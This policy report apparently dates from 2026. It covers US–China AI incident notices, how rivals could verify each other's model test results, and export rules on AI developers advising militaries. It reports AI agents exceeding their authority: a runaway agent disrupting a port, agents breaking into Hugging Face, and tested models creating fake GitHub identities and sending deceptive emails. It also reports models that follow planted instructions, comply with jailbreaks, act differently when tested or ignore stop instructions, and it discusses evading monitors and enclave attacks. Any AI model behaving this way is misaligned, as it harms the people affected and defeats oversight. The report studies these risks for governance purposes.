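> The agent used the model, instructions and tools described in Annex A. It entered through the software fault described in Annex B. Annex C explains why the company's safeguards failed. Annex D describes the monitor that detected the agent, and the behaviour that triggered it.

| Version | What it reveals about capability | What it reveals about weaknesses | What it reveals about detection |
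|---|---|---|---|
| Short | That an American agent can disrupt this port, which China would probably find out anyway | That the company lost control of its agent | Roughly how long the company took to notice |
| Practical | How far the agent got | Which of the port's systems it altered | Which of the agent's actions the company recorded |
| Full | Which model can do this, and with what tools | The software fault and the safeguard that failed | What the monitor looks for, and so what it may miss |

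The United States should send the short notice at once and the practical one as soon as the company has the details. The short notice would shorten the American lead by almost no time, and the practical one by very little. The full account could save a Chinese laboratory significant time in building its own agents, and it would help a Chinese hacker avoid the company's monitor. The full account also isn't needed to get the cranes moving.

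The company should report the software fault separately, to the maker of the scheduling program, who can fix it for every port. The export rules on software flaws allow this because the maker is responsible for the repair. If American ports use the same program, describing the fault to the Chinese government would also show it how to disrupt those ports.

Even short notices would reveal more as they accumulated. From 20 of them, Chinese analysts could estimate how quickly American companies usually detect a runaway agent. Rounding the reported times would make this harder, though too much rounding would make the notices less useful to engineers.

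### False notices

A government that was deliberately attacking the port could send the same short notice to delay a response. The United States and China have had trouble with promises that depend on intent. In 2015 they pledged not to knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets, and Kimmel argues that the pledge failed partly because neither trusted the other to judge intent.

How much a notice should reassure Beijing depends on how often an attacker would bother to lie. Suppose Chinese analysts first see a 30% chance that the failure in Xiamen is an attack. They think the United States would send a notice after 90% of real accidents, but would send a false one with only 20% of attacks. Once a notice arrives:

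chance of an attack = (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 9%

If they think an attacker would lie 90% of the time, the notice tells them nothing and the chance stays at 30%.

Once a channel exists, the lack of a notice is also evidence. With the original numbers, it raises the chance of an attack to about 77%. That is dangerous if the company hasn't noticed what its agent is doing. The two governments should therefore agree in writing that the lack of a notice does not prove an attack, although analysts under pressure may still conclude that it does.

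The practical notice is harder to fake because Chinese engineers can check it. If the traffic stops at 7.30 as promised and the earlier copy of the schedule works, the notice becomes more believable. An attacker could arrange this too, but would have to give up the attack to do so.

The sender of a notice should never ask the recipient to lower its defences. The port's operators should block the traffic whether or not they believe the explanation. A government caught lying also loses the use of the channel, which deters lies about small incidents. That won't deter a government about to start a war, so the PLA would be right to trust a notice least when American forces are also moving towards Taiwan.

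### Notices as admissions

An honest notice could be used against the sender. China could quote it in public, demand compensation or impose sanctions. Governments aren't usually responsible under international law for what private companies do, but they may be if they knowingly let the harm continue. If the agent were still running the day after the notice, the notice would be evidence that Washington already knew about it.

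Careful wording can limit the damage from a notice. After the Belgrade bombing, the United States paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families while denying any legal liability. The two governments could agree that sending a notice does not mean accepting responsibility. Congress could keep notices out of American damages suits, as it already does with reports by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Neither step would stop Chinese state media from quoting a notice. In 2001 China held the 24 crew members of the American plane for 11 days while diplomats negotiated the wording of an American statement of regret.

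That objection still doesn't justify silence in the Xiamen case, because Chinese engineers will probably trace the agent anyway, and an accident that Washington hid would look much worse than one it reported. The objection is stronger when the other side would never find out. The United States had little reason to tell Beijing about the chatbot error that nearly led its forces to board a Chinese ship. States probably won't report most such near misses through a voluntary channel.

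Chinese companies have a particular reason to worry about reporting incidents. If one of them reports that its agent broke into an American hospital, the Commerce Department could add the company to the Entity List. Washington could promise not to use the company's report as grounds for a listing, though it could hardly promise to ignore a serious break-in. Officials would then have to build any case on evidence they found elsewhere.

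## Can test results be shared and claims checked without revealing the model?

Testing models before release could catch some faults before they lead to an incident notice, and Bessent expects the American and Chinese governments to exchange practices for such testing. The governments can share a good deal about a test without revealing the model, but checking each other's reports is much harder.

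MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that each government should explain how it tests for a few technical risks, such as help with hacking or building weapons, without negotiating or making its own tests conditional on the other's. Neither side could cheat, because they wouldn't have promised anything. But if China reports that a new model failed a hacking test, American officials will still want to know whether to believe it.

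### A ladder of disclosure

Suppose an American company has tested whether its model can break into a corporate network, and a Chinese delegation asks about the test. The company could do anything from confirming that it ran the test to handing over the model.

| What the company shares | What the rival learns |
|---|---|
| That the test exists | Which danger the company takes seriously |
| The procedure | How testers set up the network and how many attempts they allow, which is enough to build a similar test |
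| The pass mark | How much hacking ability the company or its government will tolerate |
| The score | Roughly how strong the model is |
| The test items | The exact tasks, which the rival can use to train its own model |
| The transcripts | Every step the model took, including the attacks that worked |
| The method for drawing out full ability | Prompts and tools that may improve the rival's own models the same day |
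| Access to the model | Whatever the rival can find out by asking, plus answers to train on |
| The weights | Everything the model can do, with the option of removing its safeguards |

A test's pass mark can itself be sensitive. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified hacking benchmark to decide which American models need special government review. According to Asia Society, officials were concerned that publishing the thresholds could reveal sensitive information about cyber operations. A rival who knew the pass mark might infer which attacks American networks can withstand. American officials do, however, publish Chinese models' scores on public hacking tests.

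Testers also reveal more when they break a score down. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government testing bodies, gives Moonshot's model 32% on ExploitBench. It also reports that Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious stage, running an attacker's own code, in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it in 20 on average. Moonshot can learn how its model ranks from the total score, but its engineers can use the breakdown to see what to work on.

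Transcripts reveal far more about the model. CAISI uses a hacking benchmark with 285 challenges and allows each model about a million tokens per challenge. A full set of transcripts could therefore run to hundreds of millions of tokens, which would be useful for training another model to imitate the one tested.

For a first exchange, it makes sense to share the procedure and the total score on a public test, and to withhold the pass mark and everything below the score in the table. But if the company won't explain how it tried to draw out the model's full ability, a score of 20% could mean that the model is weak or that the testers didn't try very hard.

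### Which work is easiest to share?

Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of joint work: verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. They judge work on verification (ways to check a claim) and protocols (agreed procedures and best practices) to be less challenging for rivals than the other two.

One argument is that verification should reveal little because it only confirms what a party has already claimed. A method for checking how much computing power a training run used doesn't help anyone train a better model. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Shared infrastructure is riskier because the same computers can test a safe model or train a dangerous one. Sharing evaluations can reveal methods for getting better results, and it gives a rival a way to measure its progress towards a dangerous ability.

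The United States and China share some concerns that protocols could record. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, analysed 44 American and Chinese documents and found that both countries worry about unreliable systems and opaque algorithms. But they collected the documents in April 2024, and the Trump administration has since revoked one of the main American ones.

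The ranking is weakest when research is put into practice. Two teams can study how to count chips in a data centre without learning any secrets, but an inspector counting them there also sees the security systems. Verification methods may therefore be hard to use even if they are easy to develop together. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge the risk of such exposure.

Protocols are safest to share when they are vague. "Test for hacking before release" reveals nothing, but a protocol that specifies the tools, the number of attempts and the score that should delay a release is effectively an evaluation. The ranking is a reasonable guide to where talks can start, but it deliberately leaves out benefits, so it is a poor guide to which talks are worth the most. A protocol that describes what every laboratory already does, for example, may not prevent any accidents.

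### What allies found by testing together

Small differences in method can lead careful testers to different scores for the same model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of allies that doesn't include China, found this in November 2024 when it ran a joint pilot test on Meta's Llama 3.1.

CAISI has the same trouble when it tests alone. It reports that its scores on one popular programming benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because it gives models different instructions, tools and token budgets. Before relying on its results for DeepSeek V4, it reproduced the developer's score on a science test to make sure it had set up the model correctly. If allies can disagree for such innocent reasons, a gap between Chinese and American scores is weak evidence that anyone lied. The two governments should therefore compare testing procedures before scores.

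In joint testing, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, also found security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and both companies then described what they had fixed. This testing took a lot of trust. For the comparison with Kimi K3, the testers ran closed American models with some safeguards switched off, which no American company would let a Chinese government laboratory do.

Limited access made the Kimi K3 test less informative. Testers ran it in July 2026, before Moonshot published the weights, and the way the model was hosted limited them to a selection of hacking tests. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on a single benchmark, so it is less certain than their estimates for other models. They could still run a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the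 best American models averaged 28.5 steps.

### Testing Chinese models without China's help

The United States can already test many Chinese models itself, because their developers publish the weights. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on rented cloud hardware, so it could use private questions without DeepSeek seeing them. DeepSeek V4 scored 46% on a partly private test of abstract reasoning, compared with 79% for GPT-5.5, but was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

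Some of CAISI's findings are directly about safety. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were handling. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

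The United States can test Chinese models whose weights are published without offering anything in return, but China can't do the same with closed American models. This gives Chinese negotiators a fair complaint and American negotiators less reason to bargain. Published weights don't show, however, what a laboratory has yet to release or how the PLA has modified a model for its own use.

Beijing also has reason to see CAISI's scores as advocacy. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the 2025 results by saying that "American AI dominates". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI showed a widening gap between American and Chinese models in 2026, while an independent index showed a fairly steady one. Chinese engineers can rerun the public tests on the same weights, but they can't check the private ones. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause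 publishing its evaluations, though reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July.

For unreleased models, one government has to rely on the other's word or find a way to check it. The analyst Poe Zhao writes in The Indian Express (*Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*) that Chinese regulators can inspect a public service's training data and algorithms, but that no independent evaluator has a right to ongoing access during training. An American official would therefore have to trust the Chinese state's account of a Chinese company's unreleased model.

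Several technical methods could reduce the need for trust.

| Method | What it can show | What it can't rule out | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | Nobody changed a claim or file after a given date | The claim was false from the start | In everyday use |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A particular model gave particular answers | Better prompts would have raised the score | Proofs for a model with 32 billion weights, but not yet in a form that hides them |
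| Secure enclave | Agreed software ran on secret weights and secret questions | The chip maker or the machine's host interfered | Tests of one small commercial model |
| Information barrier | A yes or no answer about a secret measurement | Someone rigged the device | Prototypes for warheads, only a design for AI |

### Fixing a claim in advance

If an American and a Chinese laboratory agree to swap their scores on the same test, the one that reports second can change its score after hearing the other's, raising it to look strong or lowering it to look harmless. A hash commitment prevents this by using a hash function, which turns any text or file into a short fingerprint that is easy to calculate but, if the function is good, practically impossible to reverse or forge.

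A toy version shows the steps:

1. The American laboratory scored 71. It picks a secret random number, 4826, and writes the two together as 714826.
2. It multiplies 714826 by itself, divides the result by 9,973 and keeps the remainder, which is 1142. This is the fingerprint.
3. It sends 1142 to the Chinese laboratory, which sends back a fingerprint of its own score.
4. Once both fingerprints have arrived, the laboratories reveal their scores and random numbers.
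5. The Chinese laboratory repeats the calculation with 714826 and gets 1142, so the score hasn't changed. If the Americans had switched to 85, then 854826 would have given 5909.

The random number stops the Chinese laboratory from finding the score by calculating the fingerprint of every score from 0 to 100 and checking which one matches. The toy function is far too weak for real use, since a cheat could claim a score of 85 with the random number 4448 and get the same fingerprint, 1142. SHA-256, a standard function, has about 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints, and nobody has published two files that share one.

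Commitments would also help with private tests. CAISI says it chose its benchmarks before seeing DeepSeek's results, but outsiders have to take its word for this. If it had published a fingerprint of each of, say, 500 questions in advance, a sceptic could pick 20 at random and ask to see them. If CAISI had secretly replaced 50 of the 500, this check would expose it about 88% of the time. Revealing the 20 questions would spoil them for future tests.

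None of this shows that a score is true. A laboratory can commit to a lie as easily as to a fact.

### Proving a result without showing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes how a company could use one to prove its model's accuracy on a given test without showing the model.

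*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a method in which the company first publishes a commitment to its weights, such as a hash. The rival then sends a question, and the company returns the model's answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it.

To make the proof, the company's computer writes the model's whole calculation as a huge set of equations and turns them into polynomial curves. The rival's check amounts to comparing the company's curve with the correct one at a randomly chosen point. Two different curves of degree 1,000 can meet at no more than 1,000 points, so if the point comes from a billion billion possibilities, a false curve will almost certainly fail. The company adds random numbers to its replies so that the rival can't work out the weights from them.

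*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) points out that proofs take little computation to check but a lot to produce. Progress has been quick, though. In March 2026, the full measurements in *NanoZK* (2026) covered only tiny pieces of a model, and the figures for GPT-2, a model from 2019, were projections. By November, *Sable* (2026) described proofs for Qwen2.5-32B, a Chinese model with 32 billion weights, produced on a single graphics card. Proving one run on about 4,000 tokens took 92 seconds, after a one-time setup of about 24 minutes.

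A serious hacking test is much longer. If proving time grew in proportion, a challenge that used CAISI's full budget of a million tokens would take about 6.4 hours to prove, and all 285 challenges would take about 76 days on one card. A government could shorten that by using more cards. But the largest models have far more than 32 billion weights, and *Sable* doesn't yet have the zero-knowledge mode that would keep the weights secret.

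In September, *Beyond Training* (2026) rated such proofs as still needing research because their overhead for frontier models was orders of magnitude too high for commercial use. That standard is right for a chatbot with millions of customers but too strict for a test that two governments might run twice a year.

Proofs about training are further from practical use. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates how long they would take for models of up to 13 billion weights, but it does so by timing separate operations on artificial data and adding up the times. Nobody could use this method today to prove that a frontier model never trained on stolen answers.

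Even a perfect proof wouldn't show that the testers brought out the model's full capabilities, or that the company later releases the same weights it tested. A fingerprint of the released model could help with the second problem. The rival also has to reveal its private test, because the company sees the questions.

### Testing inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer, can hide both the test questions and the model's weights. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read it.

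Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe using one to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, with other organisations' secret questions. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI, ran one test, and Singapore's AI safety institute ran another. The procedure works like this:

1. One party rents the machine and starts the enclave. Its only special power is to switch the enclave off.
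2. The chip calculates a hash of the software inside and signs it with a secret key that comes from the manufacturer. Both parties check that this is the software they agreed on.
3. The company sends in its encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in its encrypted questions.
4. Each party approves the other's code. A party can hide parts of its code if those parts use only approved operations that can't send data out.
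5. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whichever party should have them, and shuts down.

Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the answers, and the evaluators couldn't see the weights, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI's staff read the answers to grade them. Rivals would probably want software inside the enclave to do the grading, so that only a score comes out.

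The enclave adds less than 5% to the computing a test needs, according to an Nvidia figure that Trask and colleagues cite but didn't measure themselves. They found that legal agreements and code review were the bigger burden. Model size is another limit, because they used a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips, and running a test like this across many chips is still only planned.

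The arrangement also relied on trust that rivals don't have. Google couldn't open all of its code to inspection, and AVERI accepted that. Google's own services helped to verify the enclave. More fundamentally, an enclave protects its users only if the chip makers and the cloud company, in this case Intel, Nvidia and Google, don't work together against them. A Chinese evaluator would assume that Washington could order all three to cooperate.

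A hostile host might be able to break into an enclave without the chip maker's help. In October 2025 academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which a government hosting the test would have. A data centre in a neutral country would help, but it would probably still run on American chips.

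CAISI's *Announcement* of a research agreement with OpenMined, the nonprofit that develops the software used in these tests, shows that Washington is interested in the method, but not that it would use it with China. Since China publishes most of its best models, enclaves would mainly let Chinese evaluators test closed American ones. MacCarthy and Schonander want Chinese access to American models kept off the agenda because it is so politically toxic in Washington. An enclave that released only a score would reveal far less than ordinary access, but American officials would first have to accept that distinction.

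### A green light or a red one

Arms inspectors face a similar problem with nuclear warheads. An inspector can confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead by measuring its radiation, but detailed measurements would reveal how the warhead works. An information barrier keeps those measurements from the inspector. A shielded computer compares the reading with an agreed threshold, such as a minimum plutonium purity for weapons, then shows a green or red light and erases the data.

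The United States and Russia worked on such devices with the International Atomic Energy Agency from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built a prototype together. No treaty has yet put one into regular use.

The parties could run a hacking test on the model in a secure enclave that reports only whether it scored above an agreed mark. But if the inspector may repeat the test with different marks, seven yes-or-no answers are enough to find any whole-number score from 0 to 100. To prevent this, the parties would have to fix the mark and the number of runs beforehand. Agreeing on a mark is awkward when the American one is classified.

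### Back doors in shared tools

Whoever supplies the device can build in a back door that makes its light show a false result. Developing shared tools in the open, as Bucknall and colleagues suggest, makes such a back door easier to find.

Openness has failed before, though. In 2006 the US standards agency NIST published a method for generating random numbers that depended on two unexplained constants. The next year, two Microsoft researchers showed that anyone who had chosen the constants in a certain way could predict the numbers. NIST withdrew the method only in 2014, after leaked documents suggested that the National Security Agency had planted the weakness. CAISI is part of NIST, so Chinese engineers will closely examine any tool it proposes.

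The parties also need to know that the program they run matches the code they inspected. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the public code gets an identical program, so one honest outsider can expose a substitution. Trask and colleagues recommend this for enclaves, but part of the Google system they used could not be rebuilt this way, nor can the lowest-level software that chip makers supply.

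To check hardware, the inspector can ask the host for ten identical devices, pick one at random to use, and take the other nine apart. A host who rigged all ten would probably be caught, and one who rigged a single device would have only a 10% chance of the inspector using it. Random selection doesn't work for software, because every copy has the same flaws. Instead, each side could write its own version of the test program from a shared specification, run both, and accept a result only when the two versions agree. This would roughly double the work, but neither side would have to rely on the other's code.

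## What can AI developers tell their own military, and a rival's?

Every method for checking a test result requires help from the company that built the model. An American developer can tell its own government almost anything about a model, though officials often can't tell it much in return. The developer can reach an ally's armed forces through civilian testers. But American law restricts giving a rival's armed forces personal help as well as files, and even advice drawn from public papers can be illegal.

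### Testing before release

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that created the main route for showing the American government a new model. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) deals only with hacking ability, and the process has five steps:

1. A developer asks whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
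2. Officials apply a classified hacking benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, decides.
3. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to protect critical infrastructure.
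5. The developer releases the model. The order doesn't authorise anyone to require a licence.

Officials settled the details by early August but kept them private. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either, and leaves out open models. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, employees have limited access, and logs record who uses it. Officials went through the text with invited companies on 4 August. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) cites a source who said only a handful were in the room.

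Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review or reveal that it took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, voluntarily disclosed that the company had submitted its Astra model for review.

Developers can also use an older channel, CAISI. It announced that by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, often of models with reduced safeguards or none. Its agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part.

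The order's benchmark measures how much damage a hacker could do with a model. An officer who relies on the model also needs to know how often it will misread a cargo manifest, which requires a different test. The review also comes late in development. Officials asked for models as close to release as possible, but OpenAI was still testing an unreleased model when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

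The process may also not be fully voluntary. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. The order gives the administration no power to do so, but a developer that remembered the June export letters would hesitate to ignore an official's objection.

Bessent's department helped to design the review, and he expects to exchange testing practices with China. The secrecy makes this awkward, because he can hardly explain to He Lifeng rules that most American developers haven't seen.

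Foreign employees complicate this. The order calls for protection against insider risks, and the government normally clears only US citizens to see classified information. An engineer with permanent residence doesn't count as foreign under the EAR but still can't normally see the benchmark. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. Some have since become citizens, but any large developer that staffed its safety work only with citizens would lose a lot of expertise.

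Suppose a Canadian engineer at an American company knows why its model sometimes ignores an instruction to stop. She can explain the fault to an NSA evaluator in an unclassified meeting. If the same fault appears in a secret military exercise, the evaluator can't tell her, even though she is the person most likely to find the cause. A colleague with a clearance could give her an account with the secrets removed, but it may leave out the details she needs.

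### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out in early 2026 over how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes", including the most sensitive military and intelligence work, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

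Anthropic argued that current models aren't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human, and that large-scale AI surveillance threatens Americans' privacy. Pentagon officials feared that a commander would need Claude for a lawful task and find that it wouldn't do it, though they didn't accuse the company of secret sabotage. According to *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an article on the conservative site PJ Media, the court record describes Claude refusing some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Anthropic built a version called Claude Gov to handle more of this work, but still excluded attacks without a human and large-scale surveillance of Americans.

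The Pentagon could also argue on principle that it answers to an elected president and to Congress, and that a supplier with no such accountability should not be able to veto lawful operations. The company could respond that a business is normally free to decide what it sells, and that a buyer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere.

In two letters dated 3 March, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. No American company had received that label before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The letters relied on different statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

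| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
| Kind of risk | An adversary sabotages or subverts a system | Any person denies, disrupts or manipulates the technology |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Latest reported ruling | August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

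In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no real basis for expecting sabotage. The D.C. Circuit majority did not dispute that finding but applied a broader law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the designation depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would add more.

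At a hearing in May, Anthropic's side had argued that the Pentagon could simply not buy a model it disliked, as Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported. Declining to buy Claude would have spared the company's reputation, but it wouldn't have kept Claude out of the systems that contractors run for the Pentagon, and the majority was also worried about those systems.

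These rulings give each side a partial victory. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can bar contractors from using it on Pentagon work, but the September ruling doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. Lin's order was still in effect when the appeals court ruled. The government had already appealed an earlier injunction in the San Francisco case, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its brief to the D.C. Circuit. In September, Anthropic said it was considering further review.

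The dispute's effect on frank talk about failures is harder to judge. Anthropic told a customer that its product wasn't good enough for one job, refused to supply it for that job, and lost the customer. By May, seven other AI companies had agreed to put their models on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. Any of them with similar doubts about its own model now has a commercial reason to keep those doubts out of its contract.

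The September ruling gives a developer some protection when it admits its model's flaws, because the ruling concerned restrictions rather than admissions. A company should be able to tell the Pentagon that its model mistakes fishing boats for warships without being designated a supply-chain risk. It would risk that designation if it then blocked the model from identifying ships. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought the law doesn't treat even "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as grounds for a blacklist, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

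There is little direct evidence that developers are staying silent. MeriTalk reported that in April the D.C. Circuit found Anthropic hadn't shown that the dispute was chilling its speech. But Anthropic was arguing its case publicly at the time, and a company that quietly drops a paragraph from a test report would never appear in court.

One remedy comes from aviation. American pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA instead of to the agency that can take away their licences. Developers could likewise report a model's faults to CAISI, which would promise not to tell the Pentagon's contracting officers who had reported them. The hard part would be keeping that promise when the Pentagon was a large customer for the model.

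### The NSA's request

Developers still volunteer some alarming news. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI in 2026 that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research and leave any further work to small teams that coordinate with the agency (Heise, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*). Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results. VandeHei couldn't establish whether every company paused.

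In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government (Anthropic, 2026). The companies announced no pause. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses don't affect the new American standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and urged everyone to switch to those.

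The two companies thus told everyone, including people in China, that a danger exists and how to avoid it, without explaining how an attack would work. A bank in Shanghai can follow the advice as easily as one in New York. Chinese mathematicians also learn that there is something to find, which will encourage some who might otherwise have given up to keep searching. This was hard to avoid, since few companies would replace their encryption early without being told why. The two companies withheld the dates, which makes it harder to work out how long the search took.

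A pause might keep thieves from getting a dangerous method, but it wouldn't stop a Chinese laboratory from finding it independently. VandeHei dates the private conversations to the summer, so suppose the American companies made their discoveries around July 2026. If Chinese models are three to eight months behind in this kind of mathematics, a Chinese laboratory could make the same discoveries between October 2026 and March 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish replacing their own encryption until the first half of 2027. The estimate is crude, and a longer lead inside the American laboratories would make the Chinese dates later. Still, it suggests that warning defenders quickly mattered more than stopping the research.

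The case is modest evidence that the Pentagon dispute didn't stop Anthropic from being candid with the government, because it was confiding in one part of the government while suing another. But the companies were reporting what their models could do. The case doesn't show whether they would tell a customer that a product it had bought was unreliable, which would cost them money.

### Through an ally's civilian testers

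A developer can get safety findings to an allied military without briefing its officers. Microsoft, for instance, has agreed to let the UK AI Security Institute test its models. The institute is civilian, but the British government announced in 2025 that the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence. A voluntary agreement authorises the test, and British officials can pass the findings to their own armed forces. The developer doesn't normally need an American licence to give Britain access to a general-purpose civilian model.

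The institute can be very frank about what these tests find. In July 2026 it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with some safeguards off and with access to the internet. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The institute published this embarrassing result, which both companies' customers could read. If the June export letter had still been in force, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let the British testers use Mythos 5.

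A briefing about a weapon falls under different rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Since September 2024, these have let approved organisations in the United States, Britain and Australia share many military items and services without a separate licence. An engineer at an approved American company could use this exemption to explain a drone boat's failures to the Royal Navy, if the technology wasn't on a list of exclusions.

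Allies aren't automatically told everything, and it's unclear whether any foreign government can become a trusted partner under the June order. Britain evidently knew something about the cryptography findings, because Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre publicly confirmed that the "discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". Nobody has explained whether he learned it from the companies or the NSA.

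### Personal help to a rival's armed forces

Unlike most export rules, which cover the items being sent, section 744.6 of the EAR covers a person's activities. A "US person" needs a licence to support military intelligence organisations in China and several other countries, or to support work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons in much of the world. Support includes any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist either.

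Under this rule, anyone physically in the United States is a US person. A Chinese citizen working in California therefore counts as a US person when she advises a PLA intelligence unit, even though she counts as foreign when a colleague shows source code to her.

The restriction on military intelligence doesn't cover the whole PLA. An instructor at an army logistics school probably falls outside it. In July 2024 BIS proposed extending it to ordinary military users. Under that proposal, almost any professional help to the PLA would require a license.

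The ITAR already go further when the subject is a weapon. They restrict "defence services", which include helping a foreigner to design, test, repair or use a military item, and training foreign forces, formally or informally. Such help needs the State Department's approval even if the adviser uses only public information. The department would almost certainly refuse to approve it for China, which is under an American arms embargo.

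Explaining a published paper is therefore lawful in one setting and possibly criminal in another. An engineer may lecture on why image classifiers fail in fog. But if a PLA officer asks her why his armed drone failed in fog and she works it out for him, she has probably provided a defence service, even if everything she tells him was in the lecture.

Academics have gone to prison under the ITAR. In 2008 a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, over research for a US Air Force drone project. He had let Chinese and Iranian students work with restricted data and taken some of it on a trip to China. His case involved unpublished data, so it is not a precedent for prosecuting someone who discusses only open research, but it explains why university lawyers worry about conference travel.

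Developers still have several ways to reach Chinese experts. They can publish, since a paper open to everyone is hard to describe as a service to one country's military. They can work on public standards at the International Organization for Standardization, where American and Chinese delegates sit on the same AI committee. They can also attend Track II meetings, as Anthropic did in Singapore, though the rules on persons still apply there.

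### A workshop in Beijing

Suppose an American safety researcher at a large developer is invited to a workshop in Beijing on models that behave differently when they detect a test. She has published on the subject. Two PLA academics will attend, one from the National University of Defense Technology and one who also works for a military intelligence bureau.

She first has to check whether the host is on the Entity List. BIS added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, a year after the academy helped host a meeting where Chinese and Western scientists proposed red lines for AI. She may therefore need a licence to share unpublished code even with a respectable organiser of safety talks. The National University of Defense Technology has been on the list since 2015.

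| What she might do | Civilian professor, not on the Entity List | Defence university professor | Academic with an intelligence post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present her published paper to the whole room | Yes | Yes | Probably, but a lawyer should check |
| Send an unpublished EAR99 test script | Usually yes | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |
| Give private advice on the listener's own project | Yes, if it is civilian and contains nothing controlled | Not if it involves a weapon | Needs a licence, whatever the project |

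An employee giving a talk in China can make it safer by posting her slides on an open website before she flies, with her employer's permission. She should leave her work laptop at home, because carrying unpublished technology to China is an export even if she never opens the file. If she has a security clearance, she also has to report the trip in advance.

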